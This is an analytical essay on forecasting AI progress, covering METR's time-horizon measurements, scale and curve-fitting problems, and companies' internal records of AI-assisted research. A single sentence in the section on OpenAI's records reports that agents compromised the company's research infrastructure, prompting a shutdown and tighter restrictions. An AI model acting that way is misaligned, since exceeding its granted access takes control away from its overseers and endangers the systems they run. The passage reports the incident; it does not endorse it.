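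The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. Such an error also has little effect on a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the current rate shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by about four months.

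An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. Suppose METR's times are right for four-minute tasks but twice too long for 40-hour ones. The rise from four minutes to 40 hours would then be 8.2 doublings instead of 9.2, and the true doubling time would be 12% longer. ErnestScribbler points out that such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because those people's times would understate how hard the long tasks are. The published data can't be used to test for this. When the January revision changed the tasks, the post-2023 doubling time fell by a fifth, a larger change than any of these calculations gives.

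A deeper problem is that each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's regression assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead fitted a flexible curve, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier and that the curve be the same for all models. Their curve predicted held-out data better than METR's method did.

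The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025, so a good part of that increase required little underlying improvement.

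Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially with release date, since neither method uses release dates. Their result concerns how much improvement each doubling represents. It also makes extrapolation riskier, because nobody knows whether the curve has another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks or months.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. On the messiest half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks are the most realistic.

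The objection fairly describes what models could do in early 2025, but it is weaker as an argument against the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This suggests that messiness delays when models gain a given ability without changing the growth rate.

The measured length of a task also depends on who performs it. METR had both outside contractors and the code's maintainers make some repairs to its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take someone who knows the project only 7 to 24 minutes. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon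 does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a field's time horizon is 100 times shorter but also doubles every 3.6 months, the field is 6.6 doublings, or about two years, behind. The lag would grow if the field improved more slowly.

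The doubt is greatest for work that needs judgement. Reinforcement learning suits programs and proofs, which a computer can check, but a choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI found evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

METR's November update included some of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on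 them.

Models are improving at this kind of work too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". But we can't calculate a doubling time from these two descriptions, and METR has too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because a superintelligence would also need judgement.

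*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that horizons inferred from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's tasks.

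### The capability index and the choice of axis

Epoch AI's capability index measures progress without reference to human time. It is based on item-response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have taken different exams. Each model is assigned an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the models' scores. A model is likely to do well on a benchmark if the model's ability is higher than the benchmark's difficulty. New benchmarks can replace old ones as models reach full marks, as long as some models have taken both.

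METR's method belongs to the same family, but it ties difficulty to the time a task takes people. The index does not, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note. The fit depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 100 to all of them would not change it. The zero is therefore a convention, and the size of a point is too.

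Progress looks close to linear on this index, with occasional changes of pace, but exponential on METR's chart, which includes many of the same models. The two measures agree more closely than this difference suggests. From GPT-4 to o3, the index score rose 21 points, from 126 to 147, and the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to two hours, or about five doublings. Each doubling thus corresponds to roughly four points. At that rate, GPT-4o, which scored 128, should have had a horizon of 4.9 minutes, and METR measured five or six. If a doubling is always worth about the same number of points, steady growth in points is equivalent to exponential growth in horizons.

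A made-up series of models, released a year apart, illustrates the effect. Each model scores 10 points higher on an index than the one before, and every 5 points doubles the time horizon. The last column shows how often each model would complete a task that takes a person one hour, calculated using METR's formula with β set at 0.8.

| Year | Index | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
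| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 4% |
| 1 | 110 | 4 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 120 | 16 minutes | 26% |
| 3 | 130 | 64 minutes | 51% |
| 4 | 140 | 4.3 hours | 76% |
| 5 | 150 | 17 hours | 91% |
| 6 | 160 | 68 hours | 97% |

The second column follows a straight line, the third an exponential and the fourth an S-shaped curve. For the same seven models, a plot of only the success rate would show an inflection point around year 3 and a plateau by year 6, while a plot of only the horizon would show explosive growth.

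Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of the thing being measured. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, because one degree is the same amount of warming at 5 degrees as at 30. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, that it is hitting a wall, or that one model was a big leap all need such a scale. Benchmarks, indices and time horizons all measure something related to capability, but a one-unit gain on any of them may reflect more improvement at some points than at others.

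Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example of this stretching. Even within software engineering and on a logarithmic axis, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans is a small step for an AI at one point and a large step at another. Their scale of difficulty might be a better axis, but it is based on how often current models succeed at 228 particular tasks. One unit on that scale may not be worth the same at the bottom of the range as at the top, either to an employer or to someone worried about superintelligence.

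Phrases like "5,000 times more capable" therefore have no clear meaning. GPT-5's time horizon is between 137 and 214 minutes, about 4,000 to 6,400 times GPT-2's two seconds. It is informative that the tasks on which GPT-5 succeeds half the time take people about 5,000 times as long. But that doesn't make GPT-5 5,000 times as capable, any more than an engineer who can manage a year-long project is 250 times as capable as one trusted with a day's work. On the index, the same increase would be about 50 points, at four points per doubling. Expressing that increase as a percentage would be just as meaningless, because the index's zero is arbitrary. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

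Some claims do not depend on the scale used to plot ability. If one model beats another on a measure, relabeling the units does not change their order. The date when models first complete half of a fixed set of week-long tasks also stays the same. If ability stopped improving entirely, the trend would be flat on any scale that still had room to rise, but a slowdown on one scale can be steady growth on another.

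A sharp change of pace at a particular date is also hard to attribute to the choice of scale, because a smooth relabelling stretches the scale just before and just after that date by nearly the same amount. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found such a change at Anthropic, whose models have gained points on Epoch AI's index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Relabelling could alter the factor of two but is unlikely to remove the break.

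For a forecast of superintelligence, the useful thresholds are specific things that an AI can do, such as completing a month-long research project without help. The time horizon suits this purpose better than the index, but it relies on how long people take to complete a task, and no such time exists for tasks that no person can complete. Superintelligence would mean succeeding at many of those tasks, so METR's scale can track models up to the level of human experts but cannot measure how far they exceed it.

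## Fitting curves to AI progress: can the data show a plateau coming?

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but a logistic curve also grows exponentially at first. A forecaster who suspects a ceiling can fit a logistic curve to the horizons and see where it levels off. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani did this in their February 2026 paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that the inflection point had already passed.

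### A logistic curve through METR's data

Ge and the Bastanis took the 15 models that had set records on METR's chart, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it reaches its inflection point, which came out as 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic in its 2025 paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

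A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the inflection date implies a rough ceiling. tdo lists the figures METR was publishing in August 2025, which gave o3 a horizon of 92 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes. (METR has since raised both.) A logistic through those two points with its inflection point on 6 June levels off at about 225 minutes. If the fit was right, no later model would complete half of the tasks that take a person four hours.

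Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, and said their goal was to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps this caution in its abstract but has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### The forecast against 2026

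Before the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate above the logistic's ceiling of 225 minutes. On 19 December 2025 it gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models. The confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20, so this estimate alone could not rule out the ceiling. Eleven days after the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

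The table extends three curves to November 2026, when METR reported that the best models could complete tasks of about a working week.

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic through o3 and GPT-5, inflection point on 6 June 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| Exponential from GPT-5's original 137 minutes, doubling every 207 days | 11 hours |
| Exponential from GPT-5's revised 3.6 hours, doubling every 131 days | 43 hours |
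| METR's estimate | about 40 hours |

The logistic forecast was too low partly because METR changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the forecast by the same 55% brings it to 5.7 hours, still a seventh of what METR found. METR's original exponential was also too low, but by less. The best forecast used the 131-day doubling time, which METR had published in January, before the paper came out. This was a single success over 15 months, and most of the human completion times behind the November figure are estimates.

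Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the Wharton paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates.

### Why the better-fitting curve forecast worse

Ge and colleagues scored each curve by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured horizons. The logistic curve scored 27 and METR's exponential scored 340. With horizons in minutes, these scores correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

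The scores are not comparable because the two curves were fitted by minimising different errors. Ge and colleagues chose the logistic that minimised the error in minutes. METR chose the exponential that minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts the same for every model.

If a curve fitted in minutes misses GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10%, the squared error is about 190. If it misses GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten, the squared error is only 0.09, so the 10% miss counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold one. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models and hardly at all on the first five years of data. The logistic through o3 and GPT-5 puts GPT-2's horizon at about a thousandth of a second, which adds almost nothing to its total squared error. In a fit to the logarithms of the horizons, the tenfold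 miss would count almost 600 times as much as the 10% miss.

The logistic also had three adjustable constants, while the exponential had two, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves on data they had already used to fit the logistic. They acknowledge these problems and call the comparison unfair. Another of their results shows how misleading the scores can be. They tried a curve made of two exponentials, which can imitate any single exponential if one part shrinks to almost nothing. It should therefore fit at least as well as METR's curve, but its error was 2,875. They had fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on horizons.

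It is fairer to test a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. On three of four measures of ability, including the logarithm of METR's horizons, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not pin down the growth rate. None of the eight was a logistic, so Epoch AI did not test the Wharton curve directly. But if progress had been slowing, a curve that could only speed up or hold steady would have predicted badly.

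### Two logistic curves multiplied together

The second model in the Wharton paper makes the same split between reasoning and everything else:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without training in step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows a separate logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without such training. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. On their account, base ability grew exponentially until larger models became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total growing. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until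 about July 2026 and then levels off.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, which multiplies together any number of equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every curve is growing, and their growth rates add up. As each curve levels off, the total growth rate loses that curve's share. Once the last curve has passed its inflection point, the product is already at least a quarter of its final value.

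For example, three components might have inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12. One unit of time is how long a single component takes to grow 2.7-fold while far below its ceiling.

| Period | Growth of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 81,000-fold |
| 4 to 8 | 2,900-fold |
| 8 to 12 | 56-fold |
| 12 to 16 | 2-fold |

Someone who looked only at the third period would see very fast growth just before the plateau. The theorem therefore shows that rapid progress does not rule out a plateau. It gives no reason to expect one in AI, because it assumes that every component has a ceiling and that no new component will arrive. Growth in the theorem also slows from each period to the next, while METR's doubling time has been getting shorter. Growth in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up for a while, because the model's reasoning term only takes effect in late 2024.

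The fitted model does set a limit that later data can test. In the model, both components had reached at least half of their ceilings by June 2026, so each could at most double and the horizon could at most quadruple. METR's original trend, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, reaches about seven hours in early July 2026. The ceiling would then be below 28 hours, or below 43 hours if raised 55% to account for the change of tasks. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is close to that limit but does not clearly break it. However, the model also implies that growth should have been slowing by then, but METR found horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

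The base component has done worse. OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, consistent with the Wharton model, but they began falling much faster in February 2026. Ge and colleagues had noticed a real stall, but their logistic curve could not represent the end of it, because growth on such a curve cannot speed up again after the inflection point.

They did say that a new breakthrough could keep growth going, but left it to others to judge whether one was likely. They read METR's trend as, in effect, a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes a similar argument with marketing managers, who objected to his forecasts by asking what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product. Modis would ask how often competitors had done so in the period his data covered. The answer was always "many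 times", so the trend already included such launches. By the same logic, a trend that spans the invention of reasoning models already includes breakthroughs of that size. The trend would fail if such breakthroughs became rarer, and the shape of the curve doesn't show whether they will.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. The first is that the growth of horizons has shown no sign of slowing, which rules out only a nearby ceiling. The second, stronger reason is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

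Three evenly spaced measurements determine a logistic curve. If the best time horizon is one hour at the start and four hours a year later, the curve's ceiling depends on the measurement at the end of the second year.

| Horizon after two years | Ceiling of the logistic |
|---|---|
| 14 hours | 64 hours |
| 15 hours | 136 hours |
| 15.9 hours | 1,432 hours |
| 16 hours | None (exponential) |

A 14% difference in the last measurement can change the fitted curve from one with a ceiling of a week and a half of work to one with no ceiling. METR's measurements are much less precise than that. METR (2026) reports that the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones. ErnestScribbler calculates that the intervals should be 14% wider to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

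Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how much data a logistic fit needs. They ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, then in nine cases out of ten the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true ceiling.

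METR's data don't meet the accuracy condition. They cover half of the curve only if the inflection point has passed, which is itself in dispute. A forecaster would therefore have to know roughly where the ceiling is before trusting a fit meant to find it. The simulations also measure only how well a fit recovers a ceiling that exists, so they can't show that a real process has one.

Logistic fits also tend to predict a plateau too early. Modis, who estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of these curves to historical data, warns that fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling and an early plateau, especially when the data are noisy. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. A forecaster who looks for a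 plateau in noisy data is therefore likely to place it too soon, even when one is coming.

The scale of measurement can produce a plateau too. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that four benchmark charts, which the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick had presented as exponential, show logistic growth. The essay is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for a percentage. The exponential fitted to GDPval, a test of professional tasks, would have passed 100% in April 2026. But the 100% limit is a property of the test, and scores flatten as they approach it even if models keep improving steadily. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores had already risen from about 12% to 94%.

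Time horizons have no maximum, but their scale could have caused a similar mistake. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, so models should pass through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. The leading models left that range between mid-2024 and early 2025. If they had been improving at a steady pace, horizon growth should have slowed around then, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the slowdown for the start of a plateau. Growth sped up instead, which makes it more likely that the models really were improving faster.

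### A default for trends nobody understands

A forecaster who can't find the ceiling in the data still needs to estimate how long the trend will last. In a May 2026 essay, Alexander uses Lindy's law, by which a trend should last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before the essay, and estimates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

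The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. By the same reasoning, there is an even chance that the trend is in the first half of its life and will last at least seven more years.

Those seven years are a median. The mean is infinite under this assumption, because a few extremely long trends outweigh all the others. The assumption is equivalent to using one of a family of probability distributions called Pareto distributions. Under another Pareto distribution, the mean remaining life is seven years and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Both distributions are reasonable readings of "about as long again". Astral Codex Ten concedes the difficulty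 and asks what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

The start date matters more. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as another possibility. Under his general statement of the rule, the start date is the last time the trend changed shape. That would move it to April 2024, when Epoch AI's index began to rise faster, or to October 2025, when progress at Anthropic sped up.

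| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| October 2025 | 7 months | 77% |

None of these is the chance of a plateau, because the rule predicts when a trend will change but not in which direction. Both of the most recent changes were accelerations.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some frightening level must either explain what will stop it or accept the rule's forecast. The same demand applies to people who forecast superintelligence from the trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. Under the rule, the chance that the trend lasts that long depends heavily on the start date the forecaster chooses. As of December 2026, it is roughly 80% if the trend began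 in 2019, 60% if it began in April 2024 and 40% if it began in October 2025.

The rule is only a default, and people partly understand AI progress. For example, AI companies' budgets can't keep growing at their recent pace much beyond 2030, so forecasters should expect a change around then, however long the trend has lasted.

### Ceilings with a known cause

The logistic curve has a good record where forecasters know what sets the ceiling. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease limits total cases, and health officials can estimate that number while cases are still doubling. Before fitting a logistic, Modis requires either something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, or data that already cover a large part of the curve.

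The Wharton logistic implied that AI would keep failing at most tasks longer than 225 minutes, but nothing known about chips, software or training explains why it should. The two-part model was better because it attributed the slowdown in base models to cost, and later evidence could show that the slowdown had ended.

The known limits, such as money and electric power, apply to computing, so a forecaster who uses them to predict horizons also has to assume how horizons depend on computing. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same number of doublings, the money limit would slow progress around 2030 to between 25% and 56% of its present pace, depending on how fast methods improve. The doubling time of horizons would then lengthen from 3.6 months to between six and 14 months, and the line on METR's chart would become less steep without levelling off. This forecast could also be wrong,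 but signs of a slowdown would appear in the companies' spending before they appeared in the horizons.

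## Records of AI at work inside the companies that build it

AI companies keep records of the work their staff hand to AI. These records are messier than test results such as time horizons and index scores, but they cover AI research itself, the work that would drive an intelligence explosion.

### OpenAI's record of its researchers' tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most detailed record so far. It estimates how often the company's agents, which are AI models that can run programs and act on the results, complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

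In an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI explained how it measures success. The sample is whatever researchers ask coding agents to do at work. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and doesn't plot success rates based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

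The sample is more realistic than METR's, but the measurements are weaker. Nobody times a person doing the same work, and one AI judges another's success. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the vaguest tasks, which would make the agents look better. Counting only unaided successes has the opposite effect, because a researcher may step in to save time on a task the agent would have finished anyway. In the six months before the September post, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

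METR's formula can turn these success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation treats each band as a single task length, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

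The 50% horizon doubled every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's results on its own tasks. It is about one-eighteenth as long as the working-week horizon METR reported in November. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but that estimate is much less certain because it lies far below the shortest tasks in either band.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore averages over tasks that differ greatly in how often agents succeed.

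Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success rate. In mid-August the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had risen to $2,400. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But spending measures only what goes into research. OpenAI's September post includes more persuasive evidence. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. People seem to have been getting useful answers from the agents.

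### Naam's comparison with the benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that these records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He uses a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index to estimate the length of task it should complete 80% of the time on METR's scale. He then compares this estimate with the length of task the developer's own staff see the model complete at the same rate. Naam finds that the benchmark estimate is 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The ratios are 111 and 114 for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

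Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with the 80% horizon of the leading models of 1 September, which he reconstructs as 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two bands imply. If the smaller ratios use the same internal horizons, Naam's benchmark estimates for the companies' own models are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

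The smaller ratios are more believable. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours at 50% success. Time horizons at 80% success have usually been four to six times shorter, which would put the best models at 7 to 10 hours. This roughly matches Naam's estimate for OpenAI's own model, but his reconstruction of the leading models is about three times too high.

Other evidence suggests that tests make AI look more capable than it is. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent's code passed the automated tests on 38% of real software tasks, but none of the code that METR's staff reviewed by hand was ready to use. Fixing even the code that passed the tests would have taken a person 26 minutes on average.

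A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. A growing gap would undermine them more, and Naam says the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or the extrapolated METR trend predicts.

The gap is widening faster at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In the seven months from March to October, horizons would have grown 3.9-fold on METR's trend. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by about half. Its 80% horizon grew only about 1.3-fold, so the gap roughly tripled. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A 50% success rate is useful when a researcher can quickly check the result and try again. An AI that works without supervision needs to be more reliable, because a chain of ten steps that each succeed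 80% of the time succeeds only 11% of the time.

Those months were also unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI does not say how these changes affected the agents' success at everyday tasks, but June to October is a poor period for estimating a long-term growth rate.

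One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the capability index may be the wrong measure. Its scores don't convert exactly into time horizons, but each doubling of the time horizon has corresponded to about four points. To explain a ratio of 33, the conversion would have to be off by about 20 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and o3.

If Anthropic is far ahead, that might explain part of the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI's and Google's records with the leading models. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's record with its own models. Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, a choice Naam calls irresponsible. According to a company figure reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. This success rate can't be converted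 into a time horizon without the lengths of the tasks.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR includes only tasks that a person can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible for anyone and counted as failures, success on the remaining tasks in October would have been 58% and 44% in the two bands. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44, reducing the ratio from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to make up a very large share of the tasks to explain all of it.

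### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Success at single tasks doesn't show whether research as a whole is going faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly sped up the research from end to end. Work that agents can't do, or a shortage of computing power for experiments, can hold up everything else.

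Outside investigators from METR looked directly for an acceleration in AI research and development at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on staffing, AI use, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

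The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that the factor was about two for well-specified tasks.

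Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding the scores of unreleased internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Other ways of analyzing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The public evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for how much is weak.

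The evidence about what caused the acceleration is weaker still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this estimate very uncertain, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Only the part due to AI is evidence of the feedback loop that Good described.

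Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which someone who expects a plateau would most want to read. Even for those who saw the redacted evidence, METR says, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

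The investigation did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2," without indicating how close it was to two. Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

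The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Companies' simpler measures of productivity are less reliable than either of these estimates. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. Staff surveys are also unreliable. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and warned that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In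 METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

### Changing tasks and short records

An AI agent's success rate at work depends on the tasks people give it as well as on its ability, and researchers may assign harder tasks as agents improve. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, and agents complete 40% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 37%. Later, agents complete 70% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, but 60% of the tasks are now hard. The overall rate is 43%, which understates how much agents have improved on both kinds of task. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

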